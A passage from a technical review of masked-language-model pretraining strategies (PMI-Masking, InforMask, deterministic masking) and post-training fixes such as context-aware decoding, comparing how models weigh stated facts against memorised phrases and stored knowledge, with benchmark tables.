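This fails because one strongly linked pair can raise the score of a whole phrase. Suppose "Kuala" and "Lumpur" each make up one word in a million and always occur together. Suppose also that "is" makes up one word in a hundred and follows "Kuala Lumpur" one time in fifty. "Kuala Lumpur is" then occurs two million times as often as chance would predict, although "is" follows the name only twice as often as chance would predict.

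The solution was to score a phrase by its weakest link:

PMIₙ(w₁ … wₙ) = minimum over all splits of log [ p(w₁ … wₙ) / product of p(part) ]

A split divides the phrase into two or more consecutive parts. With the invented numbers, the split into "Kuala Lumpur" and "is" gives a ratio of 2, so the base-2 score falls from about 21 to 1. In BERT's training text, the naive measure ranked "Kuala Lumpur is" around 43,000th among three-word sequences and "editor in chief" around 210,000th. Under the new measure, "Kuala Lumpur is" dropped to about 1.6 millionth and "editor in chief" rose to about 33,000th.

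Levine and colleagues ranked phrases of two to five words and kept the top 800,000. They chose that size by testing lists of different lengths against 1,000 phrases that people had labelled as fixed expressions or not. About half the tokens in the training text belong to a phrase on the list. When one listed phrase contains another, as "the united states air force" contains "air force", the training program hides the longer one. It picks phrases and remaining single words at random until it has selected 15% of the tokens.

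The next table compares BERT-base models trained on the same text with the same settings and number of steps. RACE consists of reading questions from English exams in China, and GLUE is a collection of tasks on sentences. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about a single blank when every other word is visible, expressed as the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty.

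| Masking strategy | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE | GLUE | Single-blank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 79.6 | 66.2 | 83.1 | 2.96 |
| Random spans | 80.3 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 4.30 |
| Naive PMI | 81.3 | 67.8 | 84.1 | 7.35 |
| PMI-Masking | 81.4 | 68.4 | 84.1 | 21.85 |

PMI-Masking matched the final SQuAD score of random-span masking in about half the training steps. It also beat masking based on a list of phrases ranked by frequency alone. When Levine and colleagues trained for 2.4 times as long on the same text, PMI-Masking's progress levelled off and random-span masking nearly caught up. Adding 38 gigabytes of web pages to the original 16 gigabytes of text restored PMI-Masking's lead, with 84.9 against 83.3 on the SQuAD test set. The naive list scored 83.0 on the same test with the added data, so the weakest-link measure mattered more with more data.

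The perplexity column is the most relevant to shortcuts. On average, the PMI-Masking model assigns the missing word about a seventh of the probability that the random-token model does. This may mean that it relies less on the visible parts of a phrase to fill in the rest. But its training hid such phrases whole, so single blanks inside them also differ from what it was trained on. The result doesn't show greater use of distant text either, since the rest of the passage was visible and did not make up for the lower probability.

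### Hiding "member of parliament" whole

When "parliament" is hidden, the masking strategy determines how often "member of" stays visible. The figures for random spans leave out the chance that another span covers the same phrase, and those for PMI-Masking assume that "member of parliament" is on the list.

| Masking strategy | "Member of" fully visible | Whole phrase hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens or whole words, 15% | 72% | 2% |
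| Random tokens, 40% | 36% | 16% |
| Random spans, 15% | 26% | 53% |
| PMI-Masking, 15% | 0% | 100% |

Using the rest of the text reduces the loss much more when the whole phrase is hidden than when only part of it is. Suppose an earlier sentence says that Jo represents Leeds at Westminster. If "member of" is visible and the model already gives "parliament" a probability of 0.9 from those words, the earlier sentence can reduce the loss by at most 0.11. With the whole phrase hidden, the model might give "parliament" a probability of 0.001 without the earlier sentence and 0.3 with it. The loss then falls by 5.7, more than 50 times as much.

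The rule could also introduce a new bias. Suppose the list contains "member of parliament" but not "member of congress". During training, "member of" would then regularly appear before a blank whose answer is "congress", but almost never before one whose answer is "parliament". The model could learn to prefer "congress" in Ana's prompt whatever the first sentence says. A test that used only an Ana from Ohio would miss the errors this causes for an Ana from Leeds, and the model would seem to be using the first sentence better. Levine and colleagues didn't test for such an effect.

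### Higher masking rates

A higher masking rate also hides whole phrases more often, without needing a list of them. Wettig and colleagues found that raising the rate for random tokens from 15% to 40% hides whole PMI phrases eight times as often, about as often as PMI-Masking does at 15%. At the 40% rate, a two-word phrase is fully hidden 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), which fits this finding, but a three-word phrase such as "member of parliament" is fully hidden only 6.4% of the time.

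For models the size of BERT-large, 40% masking raised F1 on an earlier version of SQuAD from 88.0 to 89.8. Even at 80%, the score was 86.2. The best rate rose with model size, from 15% for 51 million parameters to 20% for 124 million and about 40% for 354 million. When each strategy used its own best rate, masking random tokens matched or beat masking spans and PMI-Masking. Wettig and colleagues made this comparison with large models and a short training schedule, while Levine and colleagues used base-size models, so the two results aren't in direct conflict.

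A higher masking rate hides more context, but it also gives the model more words to predict. One of their experiments varies these two effects independently, and the table gives the resulting accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Tokens hidden | Tokens predicted | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 |
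| 10% | 40% | 86.3 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 |

Predicting more tokens improved the score, but hiding more of the context lowered it. If the program hides only 5% of tokens at random, "member of" stays visible about 90% of the time when "parliament" is hidden. The best score therefore came from the condition that breaks up phrases least. A model can evidently score well on such a task without training that discourages phrase completion, so the score can't be used to measure whether training has that effect.

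### Choosing blanks that carry facts

Salient span masking preferentially hides named entities, such as people and places, which a separate program finds in the text. Guu and others used it in 2020 to train REALM, a model that looks up documents before filling a blank, and found that it worked better than hiding random tokens or spans. In *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023) caution that REALM learns to retrieve facts, which is different from storing them.

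Sadeq, Xu and McAuley (2022), in *InforMask*, choose informative words without a separate program for finding names. Their rule gives each possible set of hidden words a score:

score = sum of PMI(hidden word, visible word) over all such pairs in the text

The program draws 30 random sets and keeps the one with the highest score. In a sentence about a duel between Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort, it would tend to hide "Voldemort", which has a high PMI with "Harry", "Potter" and "Lord". To save time, Sadeq and colleagues ran this procedure once, counted how often it hid each word, and used those frequencies as word-specific masking rates. Named entities had an average rate of 25%, compared with 15% overall.

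InforMask and PMI-Masking use the same statistic for almost opposite purposes. PMI-Masking hides strongly associated words together, whereas InforMask hides one and leaves the others visible as clues. InforMask may therefore give the model extra practice at the associations that co-occurrence shortcuts rely on.

The table compares masked language models after three passes through the training text. The LAMA score, which concerns stored facts, is the average reciprocal rank of the right answer.

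| Masking strategy | LAMA | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.549 | 79.1 | 66.5 |
| Random spans | 0.495 | 78.9 | 65.0 |
| PMI-Masking | 0.522 | 80.3 | 66.3 |
| InforMask | 0.591 | 80.5 | 67.3 |

Span masking and PMI-Masking did worse than random-token masking on LAMA. Sadeq and colleagues attribute this to the fixed masking budget. PMI-Masking hides "Airways" more often because it belongs to phrases such as "British Airways", so it must hide single-word names such as "Nairobi" less often to stay within the budget. Part of the drop may also come from the test format. LAMA's prompts have a single blank with all other words visible, and Levine and colleagues measured high perplexity for PMI-Masking in that setting.

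After 40 passes, InforMask reached 0.698 on LAMA, compared with 0.553 for BERT-base and 0.632 for the much larger RoBERTa-large. It beat BERT-base by less than half a point on each version of SQuAD. The improvement on stored facts was uneven. In one of LAMA's collections, the score for places of birth rose from 0.475 to 0.732. The score for "member of", the relation with the largest phrase effect in Elazar and colleagues' estimates, rose only from 0.676 to 0.736.

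### Making some mistakes cost more

Sadeq, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Improvement of Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, added a second change. Besides hiding informative words more often, at rates between 15% and 50%, they made errors on those words count for more:

L = −Σ w(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the hidden tokens i

The weight w ranges from 1 to 5 and comes from the word's average PMI with the words around it. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 at the lowest weight and 3.47 at the highest.

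They trained four BERT-base models to separate the two changes.

| Training | LAMA, T-REx facts | LAMA, reworded SQuAD questions | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.578 | 0.156 | 31.1 |
| Weighted loss | 0.592 | 0.169 | 28.6 |
| Variable masking rates | 0.616 | 0.175 | 29.1 |
| Both | 0.625 | 0.187 | 28.9 |

The variable rates contributed more than the weights. With both changes, scores on the two versions of SQuAD rose by 2 to 3 points. Scores on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, fell. Sadeq and colleagues suspect that their method gives too little importance to very common words, which include grammatical words such as "not" and "of". This is a drawback for a model that has to read statements accurately, since such words often determine what a sentence means.

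Some of the LAMA gain may come from a general preference for informative words. If the training program hides word y at the rate m(y) and weights errors on it by w(y), the loss is lowest when

prediction for y ∝ p(y | context) × m(y) × w(y)

The most informative words can therefore gain a factor of almost 17 (50/15 × 5) over the least informative ones in every context. If a sentence favours "computer" over "Nintendo" by 10 to 1, such a factor would put "Nintendo" first even if the model had learned nothing new about Nintendo.

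In one published example, the prompt was about a gaming company that advertised at Super Bowl 50. The baseline's top predictions were "computer", "electronic" and "american", while the new model predicted "nintendo", "walt" and "atari". "Nintendo" is correct, but "walt" suggests a broader shift towards names. A preference for names can't explain every improvement, because many LAMA relations require the model to choose between names that would have similar weights.

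In another prompt, a woman belongs to the Helsinki City Council and leads the local party organisation in [MASK]. The new model raised the probability of "helsinki" from 0.38 to 0.76 and moved it ahead of "finland". The input contains the answer, so the model could be copying it or using "local" to work out which place is meant. A better answer to a LAMA prompt therefore doesn't always mean that the model has stored the fact better.

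### Which strategy helps a model retain facts

Wallat and colleagues compared masking strategies on facts they knew the model had just read. They used T5-small, which also learns from hidden spans but generates its answers one token at a time. They continued its pretraining on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, fine-tuned it on some questions about those passages, and tested it on others. The model answered without seeing the passage, so it had to rely on stored facts. The table gives the average of five runs.

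| Extra pretraining | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51.2% |
| Random tokens and spans | 53.5% |
| Salient spans | 56.1% |
| PMI-Masking | 55.8% |

Salient spans and PMI-Masking performed about equally well, though results with salient spans varied more between runs. PMI-Masking did well here but scored poorly on LAMA in the InforMask study. T5 generates complete answers, which may suit a strategy that hides complete phrases, but the models and training also differ in other ways.

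Fine-tuning evidently erased some of what the model had learned from the extra pretraining. Wallat and colleagues got roughly a quarter more right answers when they either penalised changes to the weights that mattered most in pretraining or trained on the passages and questions together. The differences between masking strategies shrank when they used the penalty, so a strategy's apparent advantage can depend on how much the model forgets during fine-tuning.

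### Deterministic masking

After measuring dependence by hiding context words, Li, Li and colleagues applied their findings to pretraining. In *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022), they train models only on blanks for which a database allows a single answer.

Their example is the sentence "War Horse is an American war film directed by Steven Spielberg." The program matches it to a Wikidata triple with "War Horse" as subject, "directed by" as relation and "Steven Spielberg" as object. Wikidata lists one director for this film, so the program hides his name. If it hid the title, the sentence would have several right answers, because Spielberg has directed more than one American war film. The program skips blanks that have more than one right answer, and about 46% of the triples in the first dataset failed this check.

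This kind of blank is deterministic only for a reader who already knows the fact. Nothing in "War Horse is an American war film directed by [MASK]" implies that Spielberg directed it. The strategy therefore trains the model to store facts and recall them from the right clues, rather than use facts stated in the text.

Two extra tasks are meant to make the model use those clues. The first, clue contrastive learning, rewards it for being more confident when the subject and relation are visible:

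maximise P(O | S, P, R) − P(O | [MASK], [MASK], R)

If the model gives the object, Spielberg, a probability of 0.6 when the subject, "War Horse", and the relation, "directed by", are visible, and 0.1 when only the rest of the text is visible, the difference is 0.5. Because the task hides the subject and relation together, a model could do well by relying on "directed by" and ignoring the title. Hiding only the title would be a stricter test, since a model that relied on "directed by" would still give Spielberg the same probability.

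The second task, clue classification, gives the model three versions of a text and asks it to identify which clues remain:

- only the object is missing;
- the object, subject and relation are missing;
- the object and some random words are missing, with as many random words hidden as there are clue words in the second version.

Without the third version, the model could solve the task by counting masks. Adding it only partly prevents this, because the first version still has fewer masks than the others. However, the model now has to distinguish missing clues from other missing words.

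### How much determinism adds

Li and colleagues continued training RoBERTa-base, a masked model, on Wikipedia text with each strategy. They tested each resulting model on ParaRel, a set of cloze prompts with almost nine wordings per fact on average. Consistency is again the percentage of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer, and the joint score requires answers to be both correct and consistent.

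| Further training | Accuracy | Consistency | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| Random tokens | 43.4 | 58.8 | 24.7 |
| Whole words | 44.0 | 59.0 | 25.9 |
| Salient spans | 43.9 | 60.5 | 26.5 |
| Objects, any number of answers | 44.4 | 63.7 | 28.0 |
| Objects with one answer | 45.3 | 64.7 | 29.4 |
| The same, with contrastive task | 45.9 | 65.5 | 29.5 |
| The same, with both clue tasks | 46.0 | 64.5 | 29.6 |
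| The same, with more data and steps | 49.4 | 67.1 | 33.4 |

The joint score is 13 points higher with deterministic masking than with no further training. About 8 of those points come from further training on Wikipedia with random masks. Hiding only objects adds 3.3 points, requiring a single answer adds 1.4, and the two clue tasks together add less than 0.3. The strategy's central idea seems to help, but it accounts for a small part of the total gain.

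Deterministic masking also improved accuracy from 33.1% to 38.6% on facts whose triples were absent from the further training data. Random masking on the same kind of text reached 35.5%. The extra training may have made it easier for the model to recall facts it had learned earlier.

The next table compares tests of stored facts with a test in which the answer is in the text. The last column is the average F1 on six sets of questions about passages, after fine-tuning on each set separately.

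| Further training of RoBERTa-base | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 10.5 | 80.78 |
| Random tokens | 25.0 | 14.2 | 80.53 |
| Salient spans | 29.1 | 15.0 | 80.85 |
| Objects with one answer | 33.0 | 16.3 | 80.83 |
| The same, with both clue tasks | 32.2 | 16.2 | 80.94 |
| The same, with more data and steps | 35.4 | 19.4 | 80.96 |

Deterministic masking scores 8 points higher than masking random tokens on LAMA, but only 2 points higher on WIKI-UNI, where every answer to a relation is equally common. Part of the LAMA gain probably comes from a better match with LAMA's most frequent answers. In the last column, even the model with the most training improved by less than 0.2 points.

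Li and colleagues also tested BART on questions without passages. BART reads a text with hidden parts and generates the complete version. With all the changes and the extra data, its share of exactly right answers on TriviaQA rose from 17.5% to 20.6%. Without the extra data or the clue tasks, deterministic masking and salient span masking both scored 19.2%.

### Better scores and weaker shortcuts

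These studies come closest to testing facts in context when they score models on questions about passages, but those scores can't show whether a memorised phrase would override a fact in the passage. On SQuAD, a fine-tuned model answers by marking words in the passage. If the passage says that Ana was elected to the US Congress and never mentions a parliament, the model can't answer "parliament", however strongly it associates the word with "member of". A higher score therefore doesn't show that the shortcut has weakened.

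LAMA has the opposite problem, because its prompts usually state no fact that competes with the phrase. A model can score higher on LAMA by storing more facts, by matching the benchmark's common answers or by learning stronger associations. In the more direct measurements of dependence, models trained by hiding whole words or spans still depended most on the words nearest the blank.

Training harder on true facts might make a model less likely to follow a contrary statement in its context. Suppose a short story says that someone called Lund directed *War Horse*, and is followed by the prompt "The director of War Horse is [MASK]". If the model's memory gives odds of 5 to 1 for Spielberg and the story gives odds of 20 to 1 for Lund, the combined odds are 4 to 1 for Lund. If further training raises the odds from memory to 50 to 1, the combined odds become 2.5 to 1 for Spielberg, although the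 model gives the story the same weight as before.

None of the masking studies tested this, but results for next-word models make it plausible. Yu and colleagues found that models kept to the real capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, and Gottesman and colleagues found that strong associations were harder to override from the prompt. The danger is less direct for Ana, because the model has stored nothing about her. But deterministic masking normally leaves the relation's wording visible when it hides the object, so the model also practises completing phrases such as "member of".

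### Masking strategies in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to hide words that are harder to predict or more informative. Srinivasagan and colleagues hid the 15% of tokens for which a model's predictions had the highest entropy, meaning the probability was most spread out across different words. This should avoid hiding many words that are easy to fill in from a familiar phrase. It raised the average GLUE score of a BERT-size model trained on a small corpus from 73.3 to 75.0. But hiding the lowest-entropy tokens instead raised the score to 74.8, so avoiding easy blanks can't be the main reason for the improvement. GLUE also doesn't measure whether a model relies on a fact stated in the context rather than a familiar phrase.

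*Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) also steers training towards words that the model predicts poorly. *Mask Is What DLLM Needs* (2026) applies a related idea to fine-tuning diffusion models. Another language model marks the most informative parts of a text, and the training program hides those parts more often. This worked better than always hiding them, which removed too much of the context.

In the diffusion studies described earlier, Piskorz and colleagues measured context use but changed only the loss. Hong and colleagues changed the masking rates but judged the result by training speed and scores. No study from these two years seems to have trained masked encoders with different masking strategies and then compared how they respond when a stated fact conflicts with a common phrase.

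The most relevant positive results come from next-word models. *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction* (2025) hides 10 to 15% of the input while the model still learns to predict the next word, and reports better comprehension of long contexts. Models trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched models trained conventionally on 200 billion.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why masking the input could help. Its simplified model divides each text into a part specific to that text, a part containing more general patterns, and a word to predict. When training data are scarce and the network is large, ordinary training can minimise the loss by memorising the text-specific part. Masking makes the network rely less on that part and learn more of the general patterns, which improves its predictions on new text. In this model, however, the text-specific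 part is noise that doesn't help with new texts. "Member of" is usually a good guide to the next word in new texts too, so the theorem gives no reason to expect masking to weaken its influence.

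## Corrections made after pretraining

Correcting a pretrained model takes far less compute than pretraining a new one with a different masking strategy. Fine-tuning with the mask-agnostic loss made diffusion models less sensitive to extra masks, and other researchers have fine-tuned models to follow a text that contradicts what they have stored. A second approach leaves the network unchanged and subtracts its predictions without the text from its predictions with it. Most of the experiments use T5 or next-word models, and the fact in context usually conflicts with a stored fact, not a memorised phrase.

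### Training on passages with a replaced answer

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such conflicts automatically. They started with Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with passages that answer them, and kept the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. A program then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917, so "Taiwan" became the right answer.

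They tested T5, whose pretraining hides spans of text, only on questions it had answered correctly with the original passage. After the replacement, it rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases, or up to 75% when they had fine-tuned it on news questions instead. Its other answers matched neither. To compare models, they used:

memorised share = original answers / (original answers + replacement answers)

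On questions like those in training, this share rose from under 15% in the smallest T5 to at least 50% in the largest.

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the fine-tuning data, about one for every four original examples. The accuracy columns below are for unaltered passages.

| Test questions | Memorised share, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
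| Seen in fine-tuning | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New, but with an answer seen in fine-tuning | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New, with a new answer | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| News questions | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

The memorised share was already tiny for new answers, so most of what the remedy removed was probably memory from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The result is therefore weaker evidence about phrases such as "member of parliament", which a model learns in pretraining.

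The study included one masked encoder, RoBERTa, fine-tuned to mark the answer in the passage. It almost never gave the memorised answer, because the altered passage no longer contained it. However, it marked another wrong answer at least 15% of the time. Some of these errors may come from awkward passages, since human readers picked the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages they checked, compared with 91% of the originals.

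A model is sometimes right not to follow the passage. When the program replaced a date or number with a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Longpre and colleagues point out that this offers some protection against false text. They don't report whether T5 still does this after the extra training, which rewards the model for following every altered passage.

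### Separate answers from the passage and from memory

In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this loss by training T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. If a passage states that Brazil borders Belarus and Romania, the model should give "Brazil" as the first answer and "Ukraine" as the second. They also trained it on examples with an empty or unrelated passage, where the first answer should be "unanswerable".

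The table gives the accuracy of the answer from the passage, for the version of T5 with 11 billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning data | Original passage | Altered passage | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages, one answer | 79.3% | 66.8% | not tested |
| With altered passages, one answer | 80.7% | 79.6% | not tested |
| With altered, empty and unrelated passages, one answer | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |
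| The same, two answers | 78.1% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

Asking for a second answer barely changed the first. When the passage had been altered, the two answers matched in only 18% of cases, so a user could often see that the passage and the model's memory disagreed.

The answers from memory were much less reliable. They were right for 45% of the altered passages and 31% of the empty ones, which suggests that the model used clues in the rest of the altered text. On questions whose answers had not appeared in fine-tuning, these figures fell to 13% and 7%. The model therefore often repeated an answer from fine-tuning instead of recalling a fact from pretraining. The same replacement method produced all the altered passages in training and testing, so the results don't show how the model would handle other kinds of conflict.

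### Subtracting the phrase's own prediction

Another correction needs no training. A researcher runs the model once on the whole text and once on the phrase alone, then scores each word w:

score(w) = log p(w | context and phrase) − b log p(w | phrase alone)

The weight b determines how much of the phrase's own prediction the score removes. At b = 0, the score gives the model's usual ranking. At b = 1, it is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and the context, given the phrase.

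Suppose the model makes too little use of the statement that Ana was elected to the US Congress, so it still favours "parliament" by 2 to 1. The table uses invented probabilities. The last two columns show e raised to the score, which equals the second probability divided by the first raised to the power b.

| Word | Phrase alone | Context and phrase | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parliament | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
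| congress | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| washington | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 30 |

At b = 0.5, "congress" scores highest, which corrects the answer. At b = 1, the correction goes too far and "washington" scores highest, because the first sentence made it 30 times as likely as before, though it is still very unlikely. PMI tends to overrate rare words in this way. In this example, any b between about 0.32 and 0.68 gives the right answer, but the range would be different for another text.

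The subtraction amplifies any change the context makes to the model's predictions, whether or not the context states a fact. For example, putting the misprime "Talk?" before "Birds can [MASK]" makes BERT-large prefer "talk" to "fly", and the subtraction would strengthen that preference.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applied this idea to generated text under the name context-aware decoding. Their formula is:

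p′(w) ∝ p(w | context, question)^(1+α) / p(w | question)^α

It ranks words in the same order as the score above with b = α/(1 + α). The value used for conflicts between text and memory was α = 1, which gives b = 0.5.

One of their tests, MemoTrap, is unusually close to the problem of memorised phrases. The model must finish a proverb with an unusual word, such as ending "Better late than" with "early". Ordinary decoding tends to produce the memorised "never". But the instruction includes the required word, so the model can succeed by copying it. A second test, NQ-Swap, uses Longpre and colleagues' altered passages. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers before and after the correction.

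| Model | MemoTrap | Altered passages | Original passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo, 20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA, 30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5, 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

The first three are next-word models, while FLAN-T5 is a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. FLAN-T5 already used the text well, so it had less to gain. It became slightly worse on the original passages, and Shi and colleagues attribute this drop to its earlier training on the dataset.

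They did not test a BERT-type encoder, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. The test would be easy to run, since each blank needs only two passes through the network. A researcher could avoid answers like "washington" by scoring only words that have a probability of at least 1% when the full text is visible.

### When the passage is wrong and memory is right

In the *War Horse* example, the model favoured Spielberg 5 to 1 from memory alone, and the short story moved the odds to 4 to 1 for Lund. Context-aware decoding at α = 1 raises the odds for Lund to 80 to 1 (4² × 5). This is the intended result for a story about an invented director, but if the text were a mistaken factual article, the method would make a wrong answer almost certain.

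Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, measured this drawback in next-word models. They asked each model about a fact in three wordings, without a passage, to find out whether it had stored the fact. They then supplied a true passage when the model's memory was wrong, or a false passage when its memory was right. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers with ordinary decoding, context-aware decoding (CAD) and their own adaptive method.

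| Model | Memory wrong, passage right: ordinary | CAD | Adaptive | Memory right, passage wrong: ordinary | CAD | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 | 21.8 | 75.0 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 | 25.8 | 85.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 | 66.0 | 84.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 17.0 |

Even with ordinary decoding, these models almost always abandoned a correct answer when the passage contradicted it. The subtraction removed most of the few exceptions. It also did badly when the passage was right, which is surprising given Shi and colleagues' results. One reason is that these models already used true passages well, which left less to correct.

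The other reason is the form of the answers. Llama 3 copied whole sentences from the passage, Qwen shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral produced strings of underscores and scraps of web pages. A masked encoder filling a single blank can't make the first two mistakes. It could make a mistake like Mistral's, which comes from boosting words that were very unlikely without the passage, as happened with "washington".

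Jiang and colleagues' adaptive method compares the model's confidence, measured as its highest probability for any word, with and without the passage. If the passage raises confidence, the method subtracts the memory-based prediction. Otherwise, it mixes some of that prediction back in. This saved up to a third of the correct memories, but confidence is only a rough guide, since a clearly worded false passage can also raise it. The method also lowered Qwen's accuracy on Natural Questions from 60.4% to 48.4%, although those passages were reliable.

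Earlier variants also adjusted the correction to the text. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) describes a method that favours the passage only where it finds conflicting words. *CoCoA* (2025) varies the strength of the correction according to signals such as the model's confidence. In Jiang and colleagues' test, neither kept a correct memory in more than 2% of cases. Separate segments protected BERT from unrelated passages, but they would probably not help here, because a false passage about the right subject looks relevant.

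Context-aware decoding can make a model's answer wrong even when the passage it is given is accurate. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, took questions that next-word models had answered correctly and confidently without a passage, then added one that should not have changed the answer. One question was who took over the role of Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage correctly named Michael Gambon, and ordinary decoding gave his name, but context-aware decoding gave Richard Harris, the first actor.

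As a hypothetical example, suppose the passage lowers Gambon's probability from 0.99 to 0.90 and raises Harris's from 0.0005 to 0.05. At b = 0.5, Gambon scores 0.90 and Harris scores 2.24, because the correction penalises Gambon for the high probability the model gave him without the passage.

Tao and Agrawal avoid such errors by keeping the model's original prediction when the model was already confident and the passage barely changes the prediction. Under ordinary decoding, misleading passages also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, including in two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

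### The subtraction in masked diffusion models

*Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (Kim and Ye, 2026) tested context-aware decoding on LLaDA and Dream, which are masked models but not encoders like BERT. Each question came with three passages from a search engine, so the models could use both stored facts and facts in context. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers on Natural Questions.

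| Model | No passages | With passages | Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | Adaptive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 9.1 | 17.5 | 1.4 | 30.3 |
| Dream | 14.9 | 35.9 | 23.9 | 37.7 |

The fixed subtraction made both models worse. Exact matching exaggerates the damage to LLaDA, whose word-overlap score fell less steeply, from 31.9 to 16.6.

Kim and Ye's alternative chooses a weight λ for each blank at each step:

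log-score(w) = log p(w | question) + λ [ log p(w | passages, question) − log p(w | question) ]

When the weight λ is 0, the passages have no effect on the prediction. When it is 1, the model uses them as usual. Above 1, the formula subtracts the model's prediction without the passages, as Shi and colleagues' formula does. λ rises when the passages change the prediction a lot and leave the model fairly certain.

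In the main experiments, Kim and Ye capped λ at 1, so their method only mixes some memory back in and never subtracts it. In a separate comparison, raising the cap to 2 reduced LLaDA's average over five datasets from 24.9% to 13.9%, and Dream's from 33.9% to 31.4%. This evidence from masked diffusion models counts against subtracting memory, at least in answers of several words.

With adaptive guidance, the passages turned a right answer into a wrong one for 2.2% of LLaDA's questions, down from 5.1%. The second pass through the network raised the average time per question from 1.55 to 2.07 seconds for LLaDA and from 1.56 to 3.29 seconds for Dream. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) also contrasts two predictions, but gets the second by masking words the model was unsure of instead of removing a passage.

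### Replacing familiar events with letters

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, remove the familiar words from the input instead of correcting the output. A model that has often read about smoking and lung cancer together may link them even when the stated rules do not. The method has two steps:

1. Event estimation: another language model, GPT-4o-mini, finds the events in a question, such as "husbands set the alarm", and replaces them with placeholders.
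2. Event intervention: a program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder, so that no letter has a regular association with an answer.

Gui and Ji then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a next-word model, on the rewritten questions and worked solutions. They used two sets of yes-or-no questions, PrOntoQA for logical deduction and CLadder for reasoning about causes. The prompts supply the facts and rules, so both sets test the use of facts in context. Some test questions use sensible events, others swap the events to contradict common sense, and others use meaningless strings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

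| Test and amount of training | Rewritten with letters? | Sensible | Swapped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples | No | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples | Yes | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | No | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | Yes | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
| CLadder, 100 examples | No | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| CLadder, 100 examples | Yes | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
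| CLadder, 90% of the data | No | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| CLadder, 90% of the data | Yes | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

On PrOntoQA, the gain on swapped events is large and remains after training on nearly all the data. With 100 examples, however, scores fall by 12 points on sensible questions, where familiar associations had been helping. On CLadder, most of the advantage disappears with more training. GPT-4o-mini also has to rewrite every question during both training and use.

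Replacing names with letters would help with Ana only if the text names the answer. In "Ana was elected to X. Ana is a member of [MASK]", the only alternative to "parliament" is to copy the letter. But if the text says that she represents a district of Ohio in Washington, replacing the place names removes the clues that point to Congress. The method also removes any protection that memory offers against a false statement, because the model's input doesn't show which real events the letters stand for.

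### New kinds of conflict

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven remedies, including fine-tuning, better prompts and suppressing selected attention heads, on 11 next-word models. Its three datasets contained altered Wikipedia passages, real web evidence for checking claims, and short artificial statements that contradict a stored fact. On the artificial statements, three of the remedies brought every model that was not already perfect close to a perfect score, but they gave no comparable improvement on the other two datasets.

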